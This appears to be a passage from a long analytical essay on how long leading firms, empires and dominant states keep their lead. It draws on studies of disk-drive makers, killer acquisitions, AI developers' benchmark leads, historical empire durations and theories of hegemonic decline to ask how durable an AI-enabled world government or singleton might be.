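Turnover was much faster in hard disk drives than in most of these industries. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, the standard disk shrank from 14 inches across to 2.5 inches in four steps. In Igami's records of 178 manufacturers over 23 years, only about half of the established firms ever made drives of the next size, and those that did started about two years after newcomers. The other half gradually disappeared along with demand for the older drives.

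To find out why, Igami built a model of the firms' decisions and simulated what established firms would have done if they had ignored the replacement effect. Igami's published estimate is that it explains at least 57% of the difference in innovation between established firms and newcomers. The established firms held back even though they could develop the new drives more cheaply and had strong reasons to shut out rivals.

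The turnover did not continue. The number of companies making disk drives worldwide fell from about a dozen in 1996 to three twenty years later, according to Igami's *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*. Someone who looked only at the earlier period would have greatly overestimated the danger to the survivors.

### Fewer leaders have fallen since 2000

Leading firms in other industries have also become less likely to be overtaken. *Declining Industrial Dynamism* (Bessen, Denk and colleagues, 2020) estimated the chance that one of the four firms with the highest sales in an industry would no longer be in the top four four years later. This chance rose for several decades from 1970 and has fallen sharply since 2000.

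Bessen and colleagues think most of the decline in turnover among leading firms is due to software that large firms develop for their own use, and that the relationship appears to be causal. Walmart and Amazon, for example, spent heavily on systems that manage stock and speed up deliveries, and smaller rivals couldn't buy the same systems. Their paper *Declining Industrial Disruption* (2021) reports that leaders' spending on such software rose enormously compared with that of the firms just below them, but the gaps in acquisitions, research spending and lobbying did not change at the same time.

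Victor Bennett finds a turning point at about the same date using a different measure, the persistence of firms' performance, which was highest in the mid-1980s, declined until around 2000 and then recovered. Golder, Irwin and Mitra, however, found that leading brands have been much less secure in recent eras than in earlier ones. The findings may be compatible, because the brand data go back to 1921 and a firm can keep its lead while its brands change.

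Leaders can also keep their lead by buying a challenger before it has anything to sell. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) followed more than 16,000 drug projects at over 4,000 companies. Projects bought by a company with a similar drug were 23.4% less likely to continue in development than projects bought by a company without one. The effect was concentrated in markets where the buyer had few competitors and its own patent had years left to run.

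Questcor, for example, had a monopoly on a type of hormone drug used for a severe form of infant epilepsy. In 2013 it bought the American rights to a synthetic competitor and did not develop it. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their data, or about 46 to 63 a year, were of this kind. Purchases of competing projects also cluster just below the price at which companies must notify the American competition authorities, which suggests that many buyers were deliberately avoiding review.

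Figures on turnover don't include these purchases, so a leader that buys and closes its most dangerous rival looks as secure as one that nobody challenged. But the practice probably doesn't explain the general decline since 2000, which Bessen and colleagues think software explains better than acquisitions do. It also works best when a patent covers the rival product. A company that bought an AI start-up and closed it might soon face the same engineers at a new one.

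### What counts as being overtaken

In a much-quoted list from the magazine *Advertising Age*, 19 of 25 brands that led their markets in 1923 still led them in 1983. Golder and Tellis point out that the list covers a select group of markets with unusually stable shares, such as soup and chewing gum. If its survival rate were typical, the yearly hazard would be under 0.5% and the half-life about 150 years, roughly three times the longest that Golder, Irwin and Mitra found.

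Even careful studies can suffer from survivorship bias, which arises when failures drop out of the data. Golder, Irwin and Mitra left out products that had faded away, such as typewriters, according to *The Battle to Retain Market Leadership* in strategy+business. Suppose 60 of 100 market leaders keep their place, 20 lose it to a rival and 20 lose it because their market disappears. A study of the 80 remaining markets would find that 75% of leaders lasted, when only 60% did.

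How often leaders are overtaken also depends on whether one counts brands or firms. Golder and Tellis count Dreft, the first laundry detergent, as a pioneer that lost its lead to Tide, but Procter & Gamble made both, so the lead stayed within the same company.

A large market share doesn't guarantee a profit. General Electric, which owned RCA, sold the television business because it didn't earn enough, even though RCA was still the top-selling brand of colour television in the United States. A pioneer that makes a fortune before competitors arrive and then leaves the market would count as a failure in a study of market share but a success in a study of profits.

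### IBM, Microsoft and Google

Remington Rand sold a computer to the US Census Bureau in 1951, two years before IBM's first sale, but by 1955 IBM dominated the market. It still dominates the market for mainframes, the large machines that banks and governments use.

Nobody overtook IBM in mainframes, but Compaq overtook it in the next product, personal computers. IBM launched its PC in 1981 with an Intel processor and a Microsoft operating system, both of which other manufacturers could also buy. Compaq and others soon sold compatible machines. According to Igami's figures, IBM's share of personal computers sold worldwide fell from 12.3% in 1986 to 8.6% in 1996, by which time Compaq had passed it. Intel and Microsoft controlled the most valuable parts of the PC long before Compaq outsold IBM. IBM sold its PC business to the Chinese company Lenovo in 2005.

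Microsoft later had a similar experience. Windows ran on over 90% of personal computers when Apple's iPhone and Google's Android took over the phone market. Microsoft's phone software never won more than a few percent of that market, and in 2015 the company wrote off $7.6 billion from its purchase of Nokia's phone business. Profits from PC software gave it time to recover by selling cloud computing and software subscriptions, largely to businesses that already used its products. In 2018 it again became the world's most valuable company.

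Google entered web search after Yahoo and AltaVista, took the lead in the early 2000s and has kept it since, with around 90% of searches. In August 2024 a US federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained this monopoly, partly by paying Apple and others to make Google their default search engine. It spent $26 billion on such payments in 2021. In April 2025 another judge ruled that Google had also illegally monopolised parts of the market for online advertising technology.

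In his September 2025 remedy ruling, the judge in the search case banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors, but he let it keep its Chrome browser and continue paying for default placement. He said generative AI had changed the case because chatbots now threatened Google more than other search engines had.

Meta won its own case in November 2025. The US government wanted to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, but a judge ruled that the government had not proved that Meta still had a monopoly. The ruling depended largely on which services counted as part of the market. Meta looked dominant among services for keeping up with friends and family, but the judge thought it also competed with TikTok and YouTube.

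The government brought the search case against Google and the case against Meta in 2020. By the time the courts decided them, competition from ChatGPT and TikTok had weakened the two companies' positions more than the lawsuits had. During those five years, neither case would have posed much threat to a leader that could keep out new competitors.

### Leadership among AI developers

OpenAI had a clear lead for about a year after it released GPT-4 in March 2023. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two anonymous models, GPT-4 stayed first until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in March 2024. OpenAI regained first place about two weeks later.

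Leads on Epoch AI's capability index have also been short. The leader changed about every four months between September 2024 and June 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later held the record, at 169, until Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on November 9, 2026. By November 17, Epoch AI had reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it.

AI companies' shares of customers have changed more slowly than their test scores. The table combines estimates by Similarweb, which measures web traffic, and Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, with approximate revenue figures from the AI companies.

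| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to chatbot websites (Similarweb) | January 2025: ChatGPT 87%, Google's Gemini 6% | January 2026: ChatGPT 65%, Gemini 22% |
| Business spending on language models (Menlo Ventures) | 2023: OpenAI 50%, Anthropic 12% | 2025: OpenAI 27%, Anthropic 40% |
| Annualised revenue | End of 2024: OpenAI $6 billion, Anthropic $1 billion | End of 2025: OpenAI $20 billion, Anthropic $9 billion |

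ChatGPT has been the most popular chatbot since its launch in 2022, whichever company had the best model. Among business customers, who can often switch by changing a few lines of code, OpenAI lost first place within two years. The ratio of OpenAI's revenue to Anthropic's fell from six to a little over two, although OpenAI added more revenue in dollars during 2025.

The record of top scores may also exaggerate how often one company overtakes another. Suppose one company's internal models are always a month ahead of its rival's. It releases models in January and July, and the rival releases them in April and October. Each release is better than the other company's most recent one, so the public lead changes four times a year even though the first company is always ahead internally.

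### A company that kept its models to itself

All these companies sell access to their models, so their scores can't show how much longer a company might lead if it kept its best models secret.

Partial secrecy has not delayed rivals for long. When OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it hid most of the model's reasoning so that rivals couldn't train on it. DeepSeek's R1 came close to o1's performance four months later. But OpenAI's announcement had already given rivals clues, so this case is little evidence of how long a lead would last if outsiders had never heard of the system.

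The software that Bessen and colleagues studied is a closer comparison. Walmart used its stock-management system to sell groceries rather than selling the system to other shops, and leaders that invested in software for their own use became harder to displace. An AI company could likewise sell drugs, designs or software that its AI had produced, without letting customers use the AI itself. It would still have revenue, and rivals could learn only from the finished products.

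The trading firm Renaissance Technologies has done something like this for decades. It keeps its mathematical methods secret, and its main fund earned an average of about 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018. At that rate, $1 billion would grow to more than the value of all the world's shares in less than thirty years. But the firm limited the fund to around $10 billion and paid out the profits, because larger trades would have moved prices against it. The firm stayed ahead without becoming dominant because its methods exploited a limited opportunity. An AI that could do most kinds of work would have far more room to grow.

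## How long empires and leading states have lasted

Empires, unlike companies, had no government above them, so their record is closer evidence about how long one power could dominate the world.

### Measuring how long a state lasts

The political scientist Rein Taagepera measured empires by the land they controlled, mostly using maps in historical atlases. In *Size and Duration of Empires* (1978), he starts counting when an empire first reaches 80% of its stable maximum size, which leaves out brief conquests. He stops when it has shrunk to half that maximum. Egypt's New Kingdom had a stable maximum of about 850,000 square kilometres. It passed 680,000 around 1500 BCE and fell to about 420,000 around 1000 BCE, so by this measure it lasted 500 years.

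A state can outlive its empire on this measure, as Spain did. Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, puts Spain's territory at 13.7 million square kilometres in 1810 and 0.9 million in 1830.

Interruptions are harder to handle. If an empire collapses and another forms in the same place, Taagepera treats them as separate when the gap is longer than 30% of the first one's duration. The gap between Egypt's Old and Middle Kingdoms was about 270 years, or 54% of the Old Kingdom's 500, so he counts two empires. The case for separating the Middle and New Kingdoms is weaker. The Hyksos, invaders from Syria, ruled Egypt for about 80 years between the two kingdoms and gradually adopted its culture. If the Hyksos count as another Egyptian dynasty, the two kingdoms might be a single empire that lasted about a thousand years.

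The underlying history can also be wrong. Taagepera wrote that by 600 BCE the empire of the Medes and Persians in Iran was far larger than any before it. Book and Sword's *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera’s Lists of Largest Empires* (2020) points out that specialists question how large the Median empire was, and even whether it existed.

Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at Cambridge, compiled dates for more than 440 states from 3100 BCE to 2021 in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (2024). He defines a state as a set of central institutions that take resources from the people of a territory by force and impose rules on them. He uses the dates that experts commonly give for major changes in a state's form or sovereignty, so Rome's change from republic to empire can count as an ending, as can a coup that starts a new Chinese dynasty. He left out 30 cases whose statehood or dates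 were too unclear, including the unusually long-lived Venice and Papal States.

Experts often disagree about these dates. In the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025), Kemp gives three possible ends for the Byzantine Empire: its loss of territory to the Caliphates in the 7th century, the Crusaders' sack of Constantinople in 1204, and the Ottoman conquest of the city in 1453. If we count from the division of the Roman Empire in 395, the Byzantine Empire lasted between about 250 and 1,058 years.

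### Typical lifespans

Samuel Arbesman (2011) used Taagepera's figures for 41 empires that arose before 600 CE and found a mean duration of about 220 years. Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* includes the whole list. Elam, in what is now Iran, is listed at a thousand years, by far the longest duration, but Taagepera thought this figure might only reflect missing records of its breakdowns. Without Elam, the mean would be about 20 years lower.

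*On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) used a larger database of 168 empires and counted each one's full lifespan, including the years when it was small. According to *How societies evolved into fear-dominated goliaths*, Kemp's book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) gives an average lifespan of about 326 years for all states. The last two columns of the table show what each figure would imply if the yearly hazard were constant.

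| Data | Typical duration | Yearly hazard | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taagepera, 78 large states, time above half of maximum size | Median 130 years | 0.53% | 0.5% |
| Arbesman, 41 ancient empires, measured in Taagepera's way | Mean 220 years | 0.45% | 1% |
| Ciliberti, 168 empires, start to end | Mean 298 years | 0.34% | 3% |
| Kemp, states of all sizes, start to end | Mean 326 years | 0.31% | 5% |

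The chance of lasting 10,000 years is practically nil in every row. At Arbesman's mean it is about one in 50 billion billion.

Over five thousand years, empires have become much larger but have not lasted longer. Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) list 98 major empires in *Empires*. A later chapter, *Growth–Decline Patterns and Durations of Empires*, reports that the largest empires typically stayed above half their maximum size for 180 years. The typical duration is 100 years when lesser but still major states are included.

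Empires that grew slowly tended to last slightly longer. Taagepera's rough formula from 1997 gives an empire's duration as 25 times the square root of the number of years it took to grow from 20% to 80% of its maximum size. Nine years of growth would imply a duration of 75 years, and a hundred years of growth would imply 250. The correlation is weak, but if it held in the future, a power that took over the world in a few years would probably not last as long as one that grew slowly.

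### A constant risk

Arbesman found that the durations roughly follow an exponential distribution, which is what a constant hazard produces. An empire that had ruled for five centuries was as likely to fall in the next year as one that had ruled for five years. Taagepera's later data fit this pattern. Of his 78 states, 16 lasted 300 years or more, which is the number expected from a constant hazard with a half-life of 130 years.

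Ciliberti got the same result with more cases. In an exponential distribution, the standard deviation equals the mean, and in these data the standard deviation is 310 years and the mean is 298. Ciliberti cautions that a good fit doesn't prove that the hazard was constant.

If an empire's risk of collapse stayed constant as it aged, old empires were no safer than new ones, even though their rulers had spent longer building fortresses, rewriting laws and killing rivals to secure their hold.

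Individual empires might even have weakened with age while the average hazard stayed constant. Suppose half of all empires have a yearly hazard of 1% and the other half 0.1%. The average hazard starts at 0.55%, but after 300 years most of the fragile empires have gone and the average among the survivors is only 0.16%. So if some empires were sturdier than others, the average hazard should have fallen with age even if no single empire became safer. Since it did not fall, either empires were about equally fragile or individual empires tended to grow more fragile.

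### A rising risk

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, found direct signs of such weakening. They analysed 324 premodern states from Kemp's dataset and 291 from Seshat, a databank of historical societies. In both datasets, a state's risk of ending rose steeply over about its first two centuries and then stayed roughly level. The pattern remained when they excluded dynasties, which often end because of succession disputes.

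For illustration, suppose the yearly hazard climbs steadily from zero to 0.6% over the first 200 years and then stays there.

| Chance of lasting | Constant hazard of 0.45% | Hazard that rises to 0.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 63% | 86% |
| 200 years | 40% | 55% |
| 1,000 years | 1% | 0.4% |

A young state is in less danger than it would be if the risk were the same at every age, and an old one is in more. Risk rises much more steeply with age for people. Washington State University notes that a person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, whereas the risk to states levels off, so a few of them last far longer than most. The risk stops rising at 200 years, but states can last longer than that.

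The apparent ageing might also come from gaps in the records. Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, points out that some states that collapsed within a few years may have left no trace, and historians may call others revolts or interruptions, as with the eleven-year Commonwealth of England. Seshat mostly samples history once a century, so it could miss a state that lasted from 1110 to 1190.

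Wand tested a model in which the hazard is constant but the chance that a state appears in the data is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), where *t* is how long it lasted and λ is a constant. If λ were 0.01, a state that lasted 10 years would have a 10% chance of being recorded, and one that lasted 300 years a 95% chance. This model fits Kemp's data almost exactly as well as a rising hazard does, and fits Seshat slightly worse. The result makes ageing doubtful, though Wand doesn't regard it as a refutation of Scheffer and colleagues. It also suggests that the average lifespans above are too long, because short-lived states are missing from them.

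None of these studies found a hazard that fell with age, as it would if states became safer over time.

### Rulers, dynasties, states and institutions

How long imperial rule lasted in China depends on whether one measures emperors, dynasties or the office of emperor. Haywood finds in *Here today, gone tomorrow* that emperors lost the throne at a constant rate from 221 BCE to 1911 CE, with a half-life of 10 years. Dynasties lasted much longer, up to around 300 years. The office of emperor lasted over 2,100 years, through repeated civil wars and conquests by Mongols and Manchus.

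China also broke up and reunited several times. The Sui dynasty reunited it in 589 after a long period of division, the Song reunited most of it in the 970s, and the Mongols finished conquering it in 1279. The Communists reunited most of it in 1949, after decades of warlords, invasion and civil war.

Nobody did the same for Rome. After the last western emperor lost his throne in 476, the eastern emperor Justinian recovered Italy and North Africa, but no later state ruled the whole Mediterranean. Charlemagne took the title of Roman emperor in 800, but by Taagepera's figures he ruled 1.2 million square kilometres at his death in 814, when the Tang dynasty in China ruled more than 3 million.

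The database that Ciliberti used treats the Roman and Byzantine empires as one state that lasted more than a thousand years but counts each Chinese dynasty separately, which makes Rome look far more durable than China. Arbesman's list counts Rome and Byzantium separately, at 400 and 350 years.

China was reunified after periods of division, but its rulers changed. The last Ming emperor hanged himself in 1644 as rebels entered Beijing, and the Manchus who replaced him had been his enemies. A future world could follow the same pattern, with one world government after another and short periods of division in between. A singleton would exist most of the time, but no ruler or set of goals would have lasting control.

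Some institutions have outlived nearly every state. The Catholic Church is almost two thousand years old. It survived the fall of Rome, a period with three rival popes, the Reformation and the loss of the Papal States in 1870. However, it has never controlled the world, and it has changed some of its teachings. In the 19th century, popes condemned the idea of a general right to religious freedom, which the Church endorsed in 1965. Japan's imperial family has held the throne for about 1,500 years, but military rulers governed in its name for most of the time between the 12th century and 1868, and it may have survived partly because it seldom had enough power for rivals to want to take its place.

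These examples show that an institution can last a very long time, but not how likely that is. People remember the Catholic Church because it survived, and nobody has counted all the religious movements that disappeared.

### Does the record apply to a world ruler?

No past power ruled the whole world, so every empire in these studies had outsiders who could invade it, trade with it or shelter its rebels. The table shows the share of the world's land, excluding Antarctica, that some of the largest empires held, based on Taagepera's land areas.

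| Empire | Share of the world's land at its peak | Time above half of its peak size |
|---|---|---|
| British | 27% | About 100 years |
| Mongol | 18% | About 85 years |
| Russian and Soviet | 17% | About 360 years so far |
| Spanish | 10% | About 190 years |
| Islamic Caliphate | 8% | About 180 years |

States have tended to become fewer and larger over the millennia. Taagepera extended that trend to a single world state around the year 4000, though he called all such extrapolations highly speculative.

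One reason to discount the record is that outsiders caused many of the endings, and a singleton would have no outside rivals. Ciliberti attributes the constant hazard to competition between empires for the same resources, in which an empire's rivals keep improving as it does.

*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, which simulates the states of Europe, Asia and North Africa, gives a rough idea of how much this might matter. In its model, 30% of states collapse from within and growing neighbours annex the rest. If the same were true of Arbesman's empires, removing all outsiders would cut their yearly chance of ending from 0.45% to about 0.14%. Their chance of lasting a thousand years would rise from 1% to about 26%, but their chance of lasting 10,000 years would still be about one in 800,000.

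Even this may be too generous. The largest empires in the model face little threat from invaders, but they all collapse from within and don't last especially long. They collapse because their populations grow and there are too few elite positions, a problem that a state run by machines might not have.

The first argument that the historical record still applies is that internal dangers threaten even strong states. *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability* describes strong states that suffered collapse or unrest at the height of their power. Xerxes, for example, inherited the largest empire yet and soon faced revolts in Babylonia and Egypt. Ciliberti likewise finds that empires were typically still close to their average size just before they ended. According to Peace Magazine's review of his book, *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp regards large centralised empires as always unstable.

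Persian relay stations sped up messages to distant provinces, and the telegraph later made them almost instant. Both helped rulers hold more land, but empires didn't last longer. Anyone who expects AI to make dominance last longer has to explain why its effect would differ from that of these earlier technologies.

One possible explanation is that rivals and rebels could also use horses and telegraphs, whereas a world government might keep the best AI for itself and no longer need human soldiers and officials. Scheffer allows that modern technology and economic cooperation may have a stabilising effect, according to Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023). But he told the University of Exeter that we can't expect modern societies to be immune to what brought down states for millennia.

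The historical record is therefore fairly good evidence about how long a world government would last if it depended on people, but much weaker evidence if it did not. If there is a 10% chance that AI would cut a world government's annual risk of ending practically to zero, and the risk would otherwise be the historical 0.45%, then its chance of lasting a thousand years is about 11%, and better data on ancient empires would hardly change that figure.

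## Why dominant states decline or stay on top

Historians and political scientists have proposed several reasons why powerful states lose their position, and AI might remove some of them but not others. Britain is a good test case. In 1870 it was the leading industrial and naval power, and by 1945 it depended on American loans, even though it hadn't lost a major war in between.

### Britain's falling share

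The historian Paul Kennedy gave estimates of each country's share of world manufacturing in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987). kwharbaugh (2005) reproduces them in *Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, and the textbook table *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* has the same figures up to 1900.

| Year | Britain | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 22.9% | 8.5% | 14.7% |
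| 1900 | 18.5% | 13.2% | 23.6% |
| 1913 | 13.6% | 14.8% | 32.0% |
| 1928 | 9.9% | 11.6% | 39.3% |
| 1938 | 10.7% | 12.7% | 31.4% |

British factory output kept growing between 1880 and 1913, but about 1.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the world's. Britain's share of world economic output fell less than its share of manufacturing. The economic historian Angus Maddison put it at about 9% in 1870, 8% in 1913 and 6.5% in 1950.

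Some of this decline was unavoidable. The United States grew from 50 million people in 1880 to 97 million in 1913, while Britain grew from 35 million to 46 million. Once American workers were about as productive as British ones, the American economy was bound to be larger.

### The cost of holding a position

The political scientist Robert Gilpin (1981), in *War and Change in World Politics*, thought that dominance itself wears a state down. His chapter *Equilibrium and Decline* argues that once a leading state stops expanding, the cost of keeping its position tends to rise faster than its ability to pay. Gilpin divides national income into protection, consumption and investment, and the squeeze works like this:

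1. Rivals copy the leader's weapons and grow stronger, so the leader has to spend more to stay ahead of them.
2. Its allies leave most of the bill to the leader, because it will defend them in its own interest anyway.
3. Its citizens get used to prosperity and expect more private and public consumption.
4. Cutting consumption is unpopular, so the government tends to neglect defence or investment. If investment suffers, growth slows and the squeeze gets worse.

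This can take a long time. Suppose protection starts at 5% of national income and its cost grows by 3% a year, while income grows by 2%. Protection would take 8% of income after fifty years and 13% after a hundred.

Gilpin's clearest example is the Dutch Republic in the 17th century. Taxes to pay for its fleets and armies raised the price of food, workers demanded higher wages, and Dutch goods became less competitive.

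The theory fits Britain less well. Eloranta and Hoffman report in *Cliometric Approaches to War* that British military spending averaged 2.63% of GDP from 1870 to 1913, compared with 3.68% for France and 3.09% for the great powers as a group. Gilpin himself accepts that defence has taken a smaller share of income in modern times than before. British industry did weaken after 1870, and Britain came to rely on income from overseas investments and services to cover its trade deficit. But that doesn't show that the cost of dominance caused the decline.

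### Commitments made in better times

Timing matters more in Kennedy's theory of imperial overstretch. A state takes on military commitments while its economy is strong. Other economies then grow faster, but the commitments remain, so the state spends more on security and less on investment, and falls further behind. Kennedy's book quotes Lenin's 1918 remark that it was inconceivable for the relative strength of the great powers to stay the same for ten or twenty years (New Statesman, 2023).

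Eloranta and Hoffman complain that Kennedy never tested his overstretch thesis with numbers. Their own figures support only part of it. Britain's military spending reached about 27% of GDP at the height of the First World War and stayed above 50% during the Second. The wars made Britain's decline worse, but they cannot have started it, because Britain had already lost two-fifths of its 1880 share of world manufacturing by 1913. Britain lost 18.6% of its prewar wealth in the Second World War and borrowed $3.75 billion from the United States in 1946.

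Kennedy is more convincing about the 1930s, when Britain had about a tenth of the world's manufacturing and had to prepare to fight Germany, Italy and Japan at once. Before 1914, though, Britain may have spent too little on its forces rather than too much. *From the great illusion to the Great War* (Eloranta, 2007) finds that British and American restraint encouraged other states to spend more.

A dominant state can also shed commitments. Britain allied with Japan in 1902, settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, and left the Americas to the United States. This let it concentrate its navy against Germany. Such retrenchment can keep a state secure for longer, but only by giving up some of the control that made it dominant.

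Kennedy expected economic power to shift from the United States and the Soviet Union towards Japan and China. He was right about the Soviet Union and China but wrong about Japan, which stagnated from the 1990s. The United States was far more dominant ten years after his book than when he wrote it.

### Interest groups

In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), the economist Mancur Olson attributed decline to causes inside the leading state. He argued that long periods of stability let cartels, trade unions, professional associations and other narrow interest groups accumulate, and that these groups slow growth by protecting their members.

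A group that earns 1% of national income would gain by lobbying for a tariff that brought it $10 million and cost the country $500 million, because its members would bear only 1% of the cost, or $5 million. A group that earned half of national income would bear $250 million of the cost and would oppose the same tariff. Narrow groups are therefore the most harmful. They take a long time to organise, so old and stable countries have the most of them.

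Olson used this theory to explain why Germany and Japan grew so fast after 1945. Dictatorship, defeat and occupation had destroyed many of their interest groups, while Britain, which had gone centuries without an invasion or a revolution, kept its own. But Germany and Japan were also rebuilding ruined cities and copying American technology, which would have made them grow quickly anyway. The theory also fits poorly with the years before 1914, when Germany had powerful cartels and high tariffs but still outgrew Britain, which had free trade.

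### Spreading a technology

Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that power shifts to the state that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy, whoever invented it. A general-purpose technology is one that many industries can use, such as electricity. Ding disagrees with the many accounts that blame Britain's decline on falling behind in new industries such as chemicals and electrical equipment.

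Germany made the great discoveries in chemistry, but the United States pulled ahead by using machine tools and interchangeable parts in one industry after another. Ding argues that training large numbers of ordinary engineers mattered most. Japan led the world in consumer electronics in the 1980s, but American companies used computers more widely, and American productivity surged in the 1990s.

Reviewers raised several objections to Ding's book in the roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025). Daniel Drezner pointed out that a technology can take decades to spread and raise productivity, and that it is hard to predict which technologies will be general. David Kang thought Japan failed to catch up partly because it had too few people, but more because it grew complacent and put off economic reforms. On population, Ding replied that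 Japan's output reached 71% of America's in the 1990s, whereas China's is now about 65%.

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen noted that not every country that excels at spreading technology becomes a hegemon. Britain's decline shows how loose the connection can be. The United States passed Britain in manufacturing before 1900, but Britain accepted naval equality only in 1922, and the United States did not replace it as the leading power until the 1940s.

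Ding thinks that the United States is better placed than China to spread AI through its economy, and that American officials worry too much about inventions leaking. If he is right, keeping an AI system secret could hurt a leading country more than it helps, because fewer of its own companies would learn to use the system. But Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might be an exception, since it can replace the workers who would otherwise have to learn to use it. A country with few engineers but plenty of chips and electricity might then catch up quickly.

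Gilpin, Kennedy and Ding all describe independent rivals outgrowing a leading state, which could not happen to a singleton. Olson's process doesn't depend on rivals, so it could continue under a world government, but the resulting stagnation would be less dangerous to that government because it would have no rivals to overtake it.

### When rivals combine

Weaker states can counter a leader together, even if none of them outgrows it. Many international relations theorists expect them to balance against a very strong state, which means arming or forming alliances to offset its power. European states did this against Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler. In the First World War, Germany and its allies faced a coalition with far more territory, population and output. According to the World Economic Forum (2014), their position looked hopeless judged by quantity of resources alone. In 1943 the Allies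 produced about two and a half times as much as the Axis.

Alliances against a hegemon are hard to form, however, because a state benefits from the hegemon's defeat whether or not it helped, so each state would prefer that others do the fighting.

Suppose a leader has 40% of the world's power and three rivals have 20% each. The rivals can defeat the leader only if all three join, because any two of them only match it. Each would gain 4 from a successful coalition, but would lose 6 to the leader's revenge if it joined and another stayed out. A rival should join only if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that both of the others will. If each of the others seems 75% likely to join, the chance that both will is only 56%, so the rival should stay out. The leader can also break up the coalition by bribing or frightening just one member.

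Having more rivals doesn't necessarily make the leader easier to counter. If there were four with 15% each, any three could outweigh the leader by 45 to 40, so each might stay out and leave the effort to the other three.

Wohlforth, Little, Kaufman and colleagues tested the prediction outside modern Europe in *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007). They studied eight cases from more than 2,000 years of history, including the Assyrian Empire, ancient India, Rome and China, and found no general tendency towards balance. Qin, one of several warring states in China, defeated alliances against it, partly by bribing and dividing their members, and had conquered all its rivals by 221 BCE. Rome defeated Macedon and then the Seleucid Empire within a decade without fighting both at once.

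States often failed to see which neighbour was the greatest danger, or could not copy the reforms that had made it strong. The difficulty of governing conquered land, or the arrival of new powers from beyond the known system, often limited hegemons. A hegemon today would have less to fear from newcomers, because there are no undiscovered states, and AI might make distant territory easier to govern.

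Whether other states unite against a dominant one also depends on the kind of power it has. Jack Levy and William Thompson found in *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010) that European states tended to unite against the strongest army on the continent but not against the leading naval power. This helps explain why no great coalition formed against Britain in the 19th century. Its navy could blockade France or Russia but could not occupy them. An AI leader that only sold better products might provoke as little resistance as Britain did, but one that could disarm its rivals would threaten them more than any army.

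### A lead too large to challenge

Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that the United States was too far ahead for other states to counter it by arming or forming alliances. It led in military, economic and technological strength at once, whereas Britain in its prime had a small army and faced land powers that could match its military spending. The potential challengers to the United States were also close to one another, so if China or Russia armed itself, its neighbours would feel threatened long before the United States did. Wohlforth concluded that unipolarity, in which only one state is in the top rank of power, could last for decades.

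In *The Unipolar Illusion* (1993), Christopher Layne found that the dominance of France in the late 17th century and Britain in the 19th led other states to build up their own strength. He predicted that new great powers would end American unipolarity between 2000 and 2010. Few states had balanced against the United States by 2006, but *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* argued that American dominance was still eroding because other economies were growing faster.

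Layne was wrong about the date, since the United States still had no equal in 2010. But Wohlforth's argument applies only while the lead stays large, and it doesn't explain why the lead should last. China narrowed the gap mostly through economic growth, without needing allies. Much of that growth came from trade with the United States.

### Has American primacy ended?

The answer depends on the measure. The table combines Ding's figure for output at market exchange rates with approximate figures from the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

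| Measure | United States and China |
|---|---|
| Output at market exchange rates, 2025 | China at 65% of the US level |
| Output adjusted for local prices, 2025 | China about 30% larger |
| Share of world manufacturing, 2023 | China 28%, United States 17% |
| Share of world military spending, 2024 | United States 37%, China 12% |

By the measure in Kennedy's table, China overtook the United States some time ago. Michael Beckley, whose work Ding cites, thinks total output exaggerates the power of populous countries, which need much of their output to feed and govern their people. He instead multiplies total output by output per person. Since China has about four times as many people as the United States, its score is only about a tenth of the American one at market exchange rates, or about two-fifths when output is adjusted for local prices.

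Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth argued in *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023) that the world is still unipolar, although less completely than in the 1990s. Beckley went further in *The Stagnant Order* (2025), arguing that ageing populations and slow productivity growth mean no new great powers are rising. Jennifer Lind, however, compared China with past great powers in *Back to Bipolarity* (2024) and found that it already qualifies as a superpower. Kurt Campbell and Rush Doshi, two former Biden administration officials, argued in *Underestimating China* (2025) that the United States can match China's industrial scale only together with its allies.

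Political leaders have been more willing than these scholars to say that the unipolar period is over. In January 2025 the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called the unipolar world an anomaly that was bound to end. A year later Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said in Davos that the old order had ruptured, and urged middle powers to act together. Politicians have their own reasons for saying such things. The middle powers would also face the same difficulty as the three rivals in the example.

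The scholars disagree partly about how dominant a state must be for the world to count as unipolar. The American share of military spending supports Brooks and Wohlforth, while the American share of manufacturing supports Lind, and manufacturing would matter more in a long war. American unipolarity has either ended after about thirty years or survived in a much weaker form than it had in 2000.

### Striking before it is too late

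States can wait out a rival's dominance if they expect it to pass, but they may fight sooner if they expect it to be permanent. In 1914 Germany's chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, favoured war partly because he expected Russia to become too strong within a few years.

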